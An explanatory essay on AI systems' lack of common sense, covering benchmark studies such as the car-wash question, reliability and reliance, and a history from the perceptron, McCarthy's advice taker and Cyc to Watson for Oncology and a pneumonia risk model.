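# AI without common sense: ambition, capability and the risk of relying on it too soon

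## What common sense is, and what it means to rely on a machine without it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do work that takes intelligence when people do it. Its clearest successes have been in narrow fields, such as playing chess and Go better than any person, matching faces and diagnosing some infections. These programs can also fail at things that hardly any adult finds difficult, because they lack, or do not use, the everyday understanding that people call common sense. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, used the phrase in the title of a 1958 paper. The computer scientists Brachman and Levesque (2021) wrote in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* that arguably no AI system with a serious amount of it had ever appeared. People nevertheless use AI in hospitals, public offices, cars and courts. Whether this leads to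 harm depends partly on the machine, and partly on how closely anyone checks it and how serious a mistake would be.

### Everyday knowledge

People can tell without measuring whether an elephant fits through a doorway. When they hear "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York", they understand that the speaker was flying, though the grammar also allows the canyon to be. Both examples come from the *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018), a research plan. A third, which *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (2024) quotes from a survey by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, is that nobody can walk from Central Park to the Golden Gate Bridge in fifteen minutes. Recognising this requires knowing where the bridge is, which an atlas shows, and roughly how far a person can walk in that time, which schools don't need to teach.

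Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people, time and purposes that almost every adult has, and the ability to apply it unprompted. Brachman and Levesque emphasize the ability to apply it. Someone who tells a colleague to use a little common sense is asking them to apply what they know, not to list facts. A program could store millions of facts such as "if someone dies, they stay dead" and never use the right one when it mattered. Brachman and Levesque add that people get through most of the day on habit, and common sense takes over when something unusual interrupts the routine.

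How widely adults share this knowledge is open to dispute. Stankovic (2026), in *Can (Should) We Incorporate Common Sense Into AI/ML Solutions?*, reports a study in which agreement on what counts as common sense was around 80% for simple matters, such as facts about technology, and near 50% for those involving behaviour and social norms. The claim that almost every adult has this knowledge therefore seems fair for objects, distances and plain purposes, but not for manners.

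### Four kinds of system

Machines have acquired their everyday knowledge, such as it is, by different routes.

In a rule-based system, people write knowledge as rules, such as "if the patient has these symptoms, suspect this infection." The expert systems of the 1980s worked this way. Anyone can inspect the rules, but they cover only what their writers thought of. Stankovic gives the example of a program that uses a rule about gravity to infer that a dropped object falls quickly to the ground. The inference is wrong if the person dropping it is lying down, scuba diving or in space, or if the object is a feather on a windy day. Each exception needs another rule, and the exceptions combine. He conjectures that the number of cases grows exponentially.

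A learned predictor gets its skill from examples. Engineers run thousands of past cases through an artificial neural network, a mesh of simple computing units, and a training procedure adjusts the connections according to how far off each guess was. The network outputs a label or a score, such as "tumour" or "high risk". Training can build in any pattern that improves the guesses, including ones a person would dismiss as irrelevant, and the network has no written rules that people can read.

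A language model is trained to guess missing or following words. Carchidi (2026), in the policy report *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, gives the example "The dog chased the". If the network guesses "tree" and the real text has "car", the training procedure adjusts the network's connections to make "car" more likely. Repeating this over enough text produces a program that can write essays, answer questions and produce computer code. A chatbot is such a model that its makers have adapted for conversation. The model picks up a great deal of everyday knowledge from the text, but it misses some because, as the *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* points out, people rarely state the obvious.

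An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages, to reach a goal. Most recent agents are built around a language model. Ordinary software passes the goal to the model, carries out the action the model's output specifies, feeds the result back and repeats this until the job is done. An agent's mistake can therefore be an action, such as issuing a wrong refund or deleting a file, whereas a chatbot's mistake is a statement that the reader may not believe.

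All four kinds can be brittle, meaning that they perform well on familiar cases but very badly on slightly unfamiliar ones. Critics first made this complaint about expert systems. Brachman and Levesque argue that it applies equally to systems with extensive training data, because neither type has common sense to fall back on when its expertise runs out.

### Knowing a thing and applying it

In February 2026 a question went round social media asking whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, according to *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). But the car must be at the car wash. This is an unstated condition, a requirement of a task that nobody mentions because people take it for granted.

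A language model presumably has information about where cars are washed, so the failure seems to be in applying it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 1,145 requests that each assume something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and include numbers that encourage calculation. The best of twelve language models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the error 54.8% of the time, and eight of the twelve did so less than 30% of the time. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the team selected requests that a strong model had already failed. Some responses mentioned the problem and then went ahead with the impossible task anyway, which GLM-5.1 did in 44% of all requests. When the team took such cases from four models and asked only about the underlying fact, more than 90% of the answers were correct.

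That is good evidence of a gap between having knowledge and applying it, but only for cases where the response had already shown the knowledge. The follow-up experiment left out the 31% of requests that Claude Opus 4.7 carried out without objection. In those cases, the model may have had the knowledge and not used it, or it may have lacked it.

Li and colleagues studied the same question by varying the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measuring how strongly each of seven openly available models favoured "walk". Six of the models favoured walking until the distance reached somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The preference changed with distance in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance should decide the answer. The need to bring the car shifted the preference somewhat towards "drive" but did not decide the answer.

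Applying common sense also means leaving a condition aside where it does not hold. A model that always recommended driving would pass every car-wash question. To catch this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a word or two: a couch, too heavy to carry, becomes a lamp. They scored each model by

S = p(A) − p(R),

where p(A) is how often the model chooses the action that the condition demands when the condition applies, and p(R) is how often it chooses the same action after the edit has removed the condition. Perfect discrimination gives 1, and "always drive" gives 0. Claude Opus 4.6 had a p(A) of 1.00, which looks flawless, but it also applied absent conditions 18% of the time. Human raters scored 0.87, and nine of ten models scored lower, the weakest at 0.41. The comparison flatters the people somewhat, because their ratings also decided which scenarios went into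 the test. Even so, the original weakness was still visible in models from July 2026. On a question about walking across the street to have new tyres put on one's car, the average model chose driving only 46% of the time.

### Capability, reliability and reliance

Capability is what a system can do at its best on a given kind of task. Reliability is how consistently it does the task correctly across repeated runs and changed conditions. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) shows the difference. Opper, which published the test, sells access to AI models and so has an interest in the subject, but the method is simple to follow. On a single try, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive", the correct answer. Over ten tries each, only five were right every time, and 33 never were. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. It had the capability, and a buyer who tried the question once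 would probably have seen nothing wrong. Sonar, a Perplexity model, was right on the single try, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food to replace them pollutes. It then used the same argument to reach the wrong answer on all ten repeats.

Wunderlich also obtained a human baseline, the score people get on the same test, which is used to judge a machine's score. Of 10,000 people given two buttons and no further context, 71.5% chose "drive". Seven of the models beat that score. The raters in the study by Li and colleagues, who had training and time, chose the right action in about 96% of cases where a condition applied. The questions differed, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but they show that "human level" can vary by about 25 points depending on who takes the test and how carefully.

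In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and their Princeton colleagues borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering to assess an agent's reliability. They examine whether it behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it still works when someone rewords the instruction or a tool fails, whether its stated confidence matches its success rate, and how bad its failures are. Their measure of repeatability is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs on a task. GPT-5's seven out of ten on the car-wash question would give 0.16. Ten out of ten gives 1, and so does zero out of ten, because a system that always fails is perfectly repeatable. Users need a system to be correct as well as repeatable, which is why Carchidi defines guaranteed performance as accuracy and consistency together.

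Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on two sets of agent tasks. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but their overall reliability score rose only a little, with moderate gains on customer-service tasks and barely any on open-ended research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as repeatable as larger ones. The study covers only two sets of tasks, and the group concedes that how it combined the measures was a choice. Even so, the results suggest that a more capable model is not automatically more reliable.

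Reliance is acting on a system's output, or letting it act, with little or no checking. People and organisations can rely on a machine more or less even if the machine stays the same. When an agent works as an assistant, a person reviews its output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues remark that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful in that role but unacceptable as an unattended worker.

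### What an error costs

An error can be as minor as a clumsy sentence that takes a few seconds to fix, or as serious as a wrong drug dose that kills someone. Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure would harm people or the environment, and they treat risk as the probability of a failure multiplied by its severity. Rabanser and colleagues score safety this way but leave the score out of their overall average, reasoning that an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would look fine in an average.

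With human reviewers in the picture, a rough formula for the expected harm is

harm = N × e × (1 − c) × s,

where N is the number of cases, e the share that the system gets wrong, c the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and s the average cost of an error that gets through.

In a hypothetical example, System A handles 10,000 cases and gets 10% of them wrong, making 1,000 errors. Its reviewers know it is unreliable and read carefully, so they catch 90% of the errors and miss 100. An improved System B handles the same cases and gets only 2% wrong, making 200 errors. After weeks of seeing correct output, its reviewers trust it and catch just 20% of the errors, so they miss 160. If errors are equally harmful in both systems, System B does more harm even though it is more accurate.

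The result depends on how much checking drops. Without reviewers, A would let 1,000 errors through and B 200, so B would be the obvious choice. With reviewers, B does as well as A once they catch half of its errors. B also comes out ahead if its average error does less than five-eighths as much harm as A's. It is still unclear how far checking falls in practice as a system improves. Psychologists have studied the mechanism in experiments and call it automation bias: the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own evidence, or to stop looking for errors.

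A machine's lack of common sense probably makes its reviewers' job harder too. "Fifty metres is a short distance, so walking is more efficient" contains no false statement and no odd phrase. To spot the mistake, a reviewer has to think of the condition the sentence leaves out, and a tired reviewer may not.

### Overreach and superintelligence

Overreach is giving a system a task or power that its reliability does not justify. Whether a use is overreach therefore depends on the checks around it and the consequences of a mistake. Letting a language model dispatch ambulances unsupervised can be reckless even if the same model is harmless as a drafting aid. Brachman and Levesque set a much stricter rule, that no system purporting to be autonomous should go into use without common sense. Their rule is hard to apply because, by their own account, nobody has yet said clearly what a system would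 need in order to have common sense. Carchidi objects only to safety-critical uses, and notes that organisations have so far mostly used language models where less is at stake.

The fear of overreach is that people will hand important decisions to machines that lack the common sense to make them safely. The fear of superintelligence, meaning a machine that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, is that it will be too capable for people to control and will act against their interests. The psychologist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis ranked overreach as the more pressing fear in their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*.

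## 1950s to 1990s: Early promises and the attempt to write common sense down

People who fear overreach assume that others will overestimate what machines can do. People overestimated AI almost from the beginning, and some of the field's founders encouraged them.

### The perceptron and the early forecasts

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a simple neural network devised by the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The *New York Times* ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* reports that Rosenblatt claimed engineers could one day build brains that would reproduce themselves on an assembly line and be conscious of their own existence. The program that reporters saw ran on an IBM 704 computer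 and, after about fifty trials, could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

Rosenblatt (1962) later blamed the press, which he compared to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. His complaint about that headline was reasonable, but he had made the claim about conscious brains himself.

The simple perceptron also could not compute some basic functions, such as exclusive-or, which gives "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The perceptron multiplies the inputs, each either 0 or 1, by weights w₁ and w₂, and answers "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold θ. Each weight must exceed θ for it to answer "yes" when only one input is 1. Two zeros must give "no", so θ cannot be negative, and w₁ + w₂ must therefore exceed θ as well. But two ones must also give "no", which requires w₁ + w₂ to be at most θ, so no weights work.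 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published this result in the late 1960s, and funding dried up soon afterwards, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series from the University of Houston. The proof does not apply to networks with an extra layer of units, but researchers at the time had no practical way to train them.

Minsky was far more hopeful about programs that manipulate symbols by rule. The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* quotes him as declaring that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". The economist Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Simon and his colleagues had written a program that proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel of IBM had one that played decent checkers. In both domains, unlike in an office or a kitchen, the rules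 were fixed and the programmer could supply every relevant fact in advance.

### The advice taker and the box in the pen

John McCarthy was more cautious than his colleagues about the field's progress. At a conference in Teddington, England, in November 1958, he said that people might not realise how far programs were from learning as humans do. Samuel's checkers program could adjust its weights and avoid positions from which it had previously lost, but no existing or proposed scheme could discover an abstract principle of the game.

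In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) proposed the advice taker, a program that people could instruct in plain statements of fact. By his definition, common sense in a program means that it works out unprompted a "sufficiently wide class" of the things that follow directly from its existing knowledge and from what anyone tells it.

He worked through one example. A man sits at his desk at home, his car is also at home, and he wants to be at the airport. McCarthy wrote the situation as a list of logical statements:

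- at(I, desk), at(desk, home) and at(car, home) place the man and the car.
- at(home, county) and at(airport, county) place the house and the airport.
- walkable(home) and drivable(county) state where each way of travelling works.
- want(at(I, airport)) sets the goal.

The program also has general rules that a person can walk between two spots in a walkable place and, if he is in the car, drive between two spots in a drivable place. From these it should deduce that the man can achieve the goal by walking to the car and then driving to the airport. Its output is the first step, do(go(desk, car, walking)).

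McCarthy's main condition was that the general facts must already be in memory, in a form not tailored to the problem. A county with n places has n(n − 1)/2 possible statements of the kind "one can drive from here to there". Since no person memorises them, he thought it would be cheating to give them to the machine. He only tentatively sketched how the program would find the right sixteen premises among everything else it had stored. In an MIT progress report, McCarthy and Minsky described a programming language they intended for the advice taker. It became Lisp, for decades the standard language of AI research, but the advice taker never got past partial versions.

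Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and a pioneer of machine translation, was in the audience and called McCarthy's paper half-baked. He asked whether it might be cheaper to take a taxi or better to cancel the flight. His most serious objection was that nobody had explained how a machine with millions of stored facts would pick out the few that mattered. McCarthy replied that the small example already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that once researchers had solved them they could easily add complexity. Bar-Hillel was closer to the truth. Much of the work over the next thirty years ran into the problem of choosing the relevant facts, and the car-wash failures of 2026 look like a version of it.

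Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, made a similar point with a children's story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." The word "pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Readers choose the enclosure without noticing, because they know roughly how big toy boxes and pens are. No dictionary of the time recorded those sizes.

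The mathematician Warren Weaver suggested in 1949 that a machine could work out a word's meaning from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel answered that this works only for an intelligent reader. When colleagues proposed giving the machine the missing knowledge, he objected that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical" because people know an unlimited number of facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. He concluded that no "existing or imaginable program" could resolve the sentence, and that translators should stop waiting for full automation and work out how human editors could best correct machine drafts. He also warned of an "80% fallacy", the belief that a job is nearly finished once the first 80% is done. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and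 predicted that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of qualified human translators.

He was wrong about the sentence itself. Today's language models can translate it correctly, though it has become a poor test because textbooks have quoted it for sixty years. Weaver's guess was better, since a model trained on the words around other words learns a good deal about boxes and pens. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue in *New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models* that models which generate a chain of reasoning before translating can use context to resolve ambiguities. This is a position paper from a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, and it relies on chosen examples.

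Bar-Hillel's objection still applies to other sentences. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) includes the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with forms of *sestra*, which means a female nurse. A translator has to infer from the men's record that the nurses are men. The benchmark doesn't measure how common such errors are, because it generally accepted a sentence only if at least eight of ten machine translations failed. Bar-Hillel didn't know how common his cases were either, but he argued that as long as they occur sometimes, nobody can promise that machine translation without a human editor will match a good translator's work.

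### The frame problem

Researchers who followed McCarthy soon found that they had to state many things that no person would think to state. He and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 and named it the frame problem. In *The Frame Problem Today*, McCarthy (1986) defines it as the problem of how to avoid having to state what doesn't change when an action occurs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* gives a small example. A red object is in the house. One rule states that painting an object gives it the colour of the paint, and another that moving an object puts it in the new place. Someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. Logic cannot establish from these rules that the object is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

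The obvious repair is to add the missing statements, which logicians call frame axioms, such as "moving a thing does not change its colour" and "painting a thing does not change its position". Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties need almost M × N such axioms. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 axioms.

People seem to assume by default that things stay as they are unless there is evidence that they changed. They have to drop that assumption when, for instance, someone moves an object into a pot of paint. Classical logic cannot express this kind of default, because adding a fact never cancels an earlier conclusion. Logicians spent much of the 1980s and 1990s building systems in which it can, and according to the Encyclopedia they have more or less solved the technical problem.

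Philosophers took up a broader version of the problem, which is still unsolved. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard and must update its stored description of the room. The cup has moved, along with any spoon in it, but the teapot hasn't. Checking every stored fact after every movement would take far too long, while checking only the facts that directly concern the robot's goal would miss the spoon. Engineers would like the robot to check only the relevant facts, but which facts are relevant depends on the task. For making tea it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, and for cleaning the cupboard it matters that the shelf is clear.

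One reply is that a robot need not be perfect, since people forget spoons too. The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered that the robot still needs some way to decide when to stop checking, and that the fact that people make mistakes doesn't provide one.

### What users saw in ELIZA, and what Dreyfus doubted

While logicians were struggling to give machines a little understanding, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT found that people would credit a machine with understanding it did not have. His program ELIZA, which he described in 1966, searched a typed sentence for keywords and rearranged the user's words by a fixed pattern. Given "I am unhappy", it could ask how long the user had been unhappy. Weizenbaum had its best-known script imitate a psychotherapist because patients assume that a therapist has a purpose in asking a question. If a patient mentions a long boat ride, for example, the therapist can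 ask to hear about boats without seeming ignorant. The program could therefore ask the same question with no knowledge of boats, and the user would still assume it had a purpose.

Joseph Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him write ELIZA, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room so that she could use it alone. Some psychiatrists proposed using such programs for real treatment. These are one man's recollections, and nobody measured what users believed about the program, but the reactions alarmed him. His 1966 paper had already noted how easily the illusion of understanding could pass for credible judgement, and added that "a certain danger lurks there." In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he concluded that people should keep some tasks, such as those of a judge or a psychiatrist, away from computers even if computers could perform them.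 His objection was moral, and better performance would not answer it, because such work requires respect and understanding between people.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus questioned instead what computers could do. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation he compared AI to alchemy, and he expanded the attack in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He thought the field had wrongly assumed that intelligence consists of applying rules to explicit facts. In his view, people in a familiar situation see what matters without consulting a list. If a programmer tries to replace that ability with rules, each rule needs a context in which it applies, and recognising that context takes further rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes his conclusion that "the AI worker is faced with a regress of contexts." Dreyfus believed that people escape the regress because they have bodies, needs and an upbringing among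 other people. He compared the optimists to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon, since he expected early successes in narrow settings to stall.

Papert replied to Dreyfus in 1968 with a memo that accused him of a string of fallacies. Dreyfus's critics most liked to tell the story of his defeat at chess. In 1965 he had written that programs could not yet play even amateur chess, and in 1967 a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT beat him. He protested that he had described what programs could do at the time and had not said they could never improve. Yet he had also argued that good players focus on the promising part of the board without calculating every line, and he doubted that calculation could make up for a program's lack of this ability. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely through calculation.

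Dreyfus thought computers could not translate ordinary language or recognize varied patterns, and machines now do both well enough for daily use. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to pick out a few promising moves. This resembles the homing in that Dreyfus described, but AlphaGo did it without the body or upbringing he thought a machine would need. However, engineers achieved these results by giving up on written rules and training networks on examples, which supports his criticism of rules.

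### Expert systems and Cyc

In the 1970s a group of researchers tried to avoid the problem of everyday knowledge by keeping to specialist knowledge. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford, held several hundred rules about blood infections and, later, meningitis. A typical rule stated that if a bacterium had a particular shape, stain and growth pattern, this was evidence, of a specified strength, that it belonged to a particular species. The program worked backwards from the question of what to prescribe, asking the doctor for the facts its rules needed.

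MYCIN performed well within its field. In a 1979 evaluation, eight specialists rated treatments for ten meningitis cases without knowing who had proposed them. They found MYCIN's treatments acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for those of five Stanford faculty members. Hospitals nevertheless never used MYCIN in routine care.

McCarthy showed in a 1984 essay that the medical program MYCIN could fail on a simple case. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of fluid loss long before the course ended. MYCIN's rules linked organisms to drugs but contained nothing about keeping the patient alive during treatment, because its developers had not needed to tell doctors to do that.

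Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who had worked at Stanford, collected similar stories. A program for diagnosing skin disease, given a description of a rusty old car, might diagnose measles. A loan program might approve a teenager who claimed to have held the same job for twenty years. Lenat thought the solution was to write down the everyday knowledge that all such programs lacked, and in 1984 he began the Cyc project at a research consortium in Austin, Texas.

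Lenat's staff on the Cyc project asked what a writer takes for granted when composing an ordinary sentence, and entered the answers in a formal language descended from McCarthy's logic. Software then combined the entries to draw conclusions. In one demonstration, a user asked for pictures of someone smiling, and the system returned one with the caption "a man helping his daughter take her first step". It made the match using entries that said parents love their children, people are happy when those they love accomplish something, and happy people often smile. Cyc also produced some odd questions. After staff entered a fact about a man named Fred shaving with an electric razor, the system asked whether Fred was still a person while he shaved, since people have no electrical parts and he now seemed to have some.

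As contradictions accumulated, the staff divided the entries into thousands of separate contexts, so that "vampires drink blood" could be true in fiction and "there are no vampires" could be true in biology. This kept the entries consistent, but the software then had to determine which context applied, the difficulty Dreyfus had described.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. After forty years, Cyc had about 25 million entries. In a 2025 history of the project, the writer Yuxi Liu estimates that it took about 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years. Rules and entries are not quite the same unit, but Lenat's estimate was clearly far too low. Cyc's company found paying customers, including a hospital that used Cyc to help match patients to clinical studies. Lenat had promised that the system would know enough to read ordinary text and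 continue learning by itself, but it never reached that point. The company also published few tests that others could repeat, so outsiders had little basis for judging the system.

The New Atlantis uses a coffee mug to illustrate why the list of common-sense facts had no natural end. People know many things about a mug without storing each fact separately. It breaks if it falls from a window but not if it falls onto a carpet, it can hold a handful of batteries, and it makes a poor birthday present for one's wife. When wind blows through the window, the mug's only relevant property may be that it can hold down paper.

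### Denning and tacit knowledge

The computer scientist Peter Denning takes Cyc as evidence of a permanent limit on what computers can do. His book *Turing's Mistake* (2026), which his publisher summarises in *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, centres on tacit knowledge, understanding that people cannot put into words. A virtuoso violinist, for example, can play beautifully without being able to explain to a pupil how she does it. Denning counts common sense as tacit knowledge, along with performance skills, feelings, everyday dealings with other people, and culture. A computer can work only on data and instructions that someone or something has encoded in physical form. Denning argues that tacit knowledge cannot be encoded, so no computer can have it.

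The weak step in Denning's argument is the inference that common sense cannot be encoded because nobody can state it. People cannot say how they recognise a friend's face, and no engineer ever wrote adequate rules for it, but neural networks match faces very well after training on photographs. What the networks learned is stored as a long list of numbers, which is a physical encoding even though nobody can read it. Cyc therefore shows that writing common sense down by hand does not work, or at least did not work in forty years with that many people, but it is not evidence against learning common sense from examples. Denning may well be right that a robot cannot grasp how a musician feels, but choosing the correct meaning of "pen" does not seem to depend on that.

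Denning concedes part of this, since he expects neural networks to develop a tacit knowledge of their own that people cannot understand. The question is then how closely that knowledge matches human tacit knowledge, which experiments can test. Results so far are mixed. On the paired scenarios of Li and colleagues, most models did worse than the human raters, but one did not, which is hard to reconcile with a barrier that machines cannot cross. Denning's practical worry applies either way. He thinks networks of AI agents that fall short of human intelligence and cannot read unspoken intentions are a greater threat than a takeover by superintelligent machines.

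### Two false alarms

The people who operated the machines still had the everyday knowledge that engineers could not write into them, and in at least two Cold War incidents it mattered a great deal. On 5 October 1960 the new American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up its own signals returning from the rising moon and warned that a large group of Soviet missiles was on its way. Officers at the air-defence headquarters in Colorado conferred at once and doubted the warning, because the system had only just gone into service, relations with Moscow were not especially tense, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting.

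The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith opened his 1985 essay "The Limits of Correctness" with a radar system that raised a false alarm because its designers had not allowed for the moon. He argued that engineers can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification, but the specification rests on a simplified model of the world, and no proof can establish that the model includes everything that matters. More careful programming to the same specification would not have prevented the alarm.

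The second case came on 26 September 1983, when tension was high because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later traced the signals to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

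Much of this comes from interviews Petrov gave years later. He put the odds that the attack was real at about fifty-fifty. Other officers would have had to act before anyone launched a missile in reply.

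## 2011 to 2022: Automated judgement in hospitals and public offices

Petrov and the officers in Colorado could act on their doubts about their machines. In the 2010s hospitals and public offices began to use software for decisions about treatment and money, and the people with reason to doubt it often had no say. Three of those systems, and a pneumonia model from the 1990s that its developers never used on patients, failed in different ways. The systems' lack of common sense explains only part of what went wrong.

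### Watson for Oncology

In 2011 IBM's Watson computer system beat the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter on the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. About 15 million people watched, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*. IBM then took Watson into medicine. Managers and the media claimed it would soon diagnose better than the sharpest doctors, according to Vuori (2023), a case study for the business school INSEAD. Watson for Oncology, the product that got furthest, recommended treatments for cancer patients.

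In 2017 the medical news site STAT investigated IBM's Watson cancer software in an article that also ran in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. IBM had marketed Watson as software that sifts large amounts of data for new insights, but its recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, who decided which facts about a patient mattered and which treatment suited each combination. For a new patient, the system showed the preferred treatment in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red, and a separate search added supporting studies. The system did not learn from whether earlier patients had lived or died. STAT's reporters watched three specialists choose the colours for treating bladder cancer that persists after six rounds of chemotherapy, a case where the specialists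 had little evidence for any option.

The system therefore contained one hospital's preferences and little about conditions elsewhere. In South Korea, the national insurance did not cover the treatment it most often recommended for breast cancer. Gaps like this came from narrow training, and hospitals could fill them by adding local guidelines, as one in Bangkok did. Another failure looks more like missing common sense. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast-cancer surgeon, sometimes asked Watson about patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. It recommended a taxane, a chemotherapy drug he normally used only when the cancer had spread there, and attached a study of patients in whom it had. Most people looking for evidence would assume that it must concern the same kind of patient.

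By late 2017 more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use Watson, and in 2018 IBM gave the number as 230, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018). Some hospitals with many specialists gave it only a background role. At a hospital in Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia, that had no cancer specialists, doctors followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time. These doctors were the least able to spot a bad recommendation, but their patients also had the most to gain, because they would otherwise have been treated by generalists with little cancer training. Nobody measured whether those patients did better. Most of the published research measured how often Watson agreed with local doctors, and even high agreement would show only that it recommended what doctors already did. Agreement was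 about 33% at a Copenhagen hospital, which then dropped the project, and as high as 96% for some cancers elsewhere.

The most serious criticism came from inside IBM. In slides from June and July 2017, the Watson Health executive Andrew Norden reported "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". According to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, the slides attributed these to training on a few hypothetical cases and a few specialists' preferences. In one example, which Gizmodo also described, a 65-year-old man had lung cancer and severe bleeding, and Watson suggested a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. STAT published the contents of the slides in July 2018. IBM called the account inaccurate and out of date, and Fortune (2018) reported that no patients had been harmed.

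Journalists had to uncover this because IBM had run no clinical trial. Norden had defended that choice by asking whether anyone had run a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison is poor, because a person who jumps without a parachute almost certainly dies, whereas a cancer patient without Watson is still treated by a doctor. Overselling and the lack of testing seem to have mattered more than any lack of common sense. A separate Watson project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had already collapsed after more than three years and 60 million dollars in spending, partly because the system struggled with the shorthand and mistakes in doctors' notes. IBM later stopped selling Watson for Oncology, and in 2022 it sold much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

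### The asthma rule

A pneumonia study in the 1990s came close to a much clearer failure of common sense. It aimed to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. This would save money and be safer for low-risk patients, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that, on one set of patient records, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

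Another program in the project learned readable if-then rules from the records, and one rule was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Rich Caruana remarks in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that nobody needs a background in medicine to question this. He and his colleagues asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than average.

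The models had estimated the wrong quantity for the decision. Training on past records gives

P(death | asthma, usual care),

but a doctor who is thinking of sending the patient home needs

P(death | asthma, sent home).

The two may be close for many patients, but for those with asthma the usual care was intensive care. One of the datasets listed 46 facts about each patient but not the treatment that followed. Most adults would guess that a dangerous condition might look harmless in the records because doctors take it seriously. The models had neither that background knowledge nor the data to work it out.

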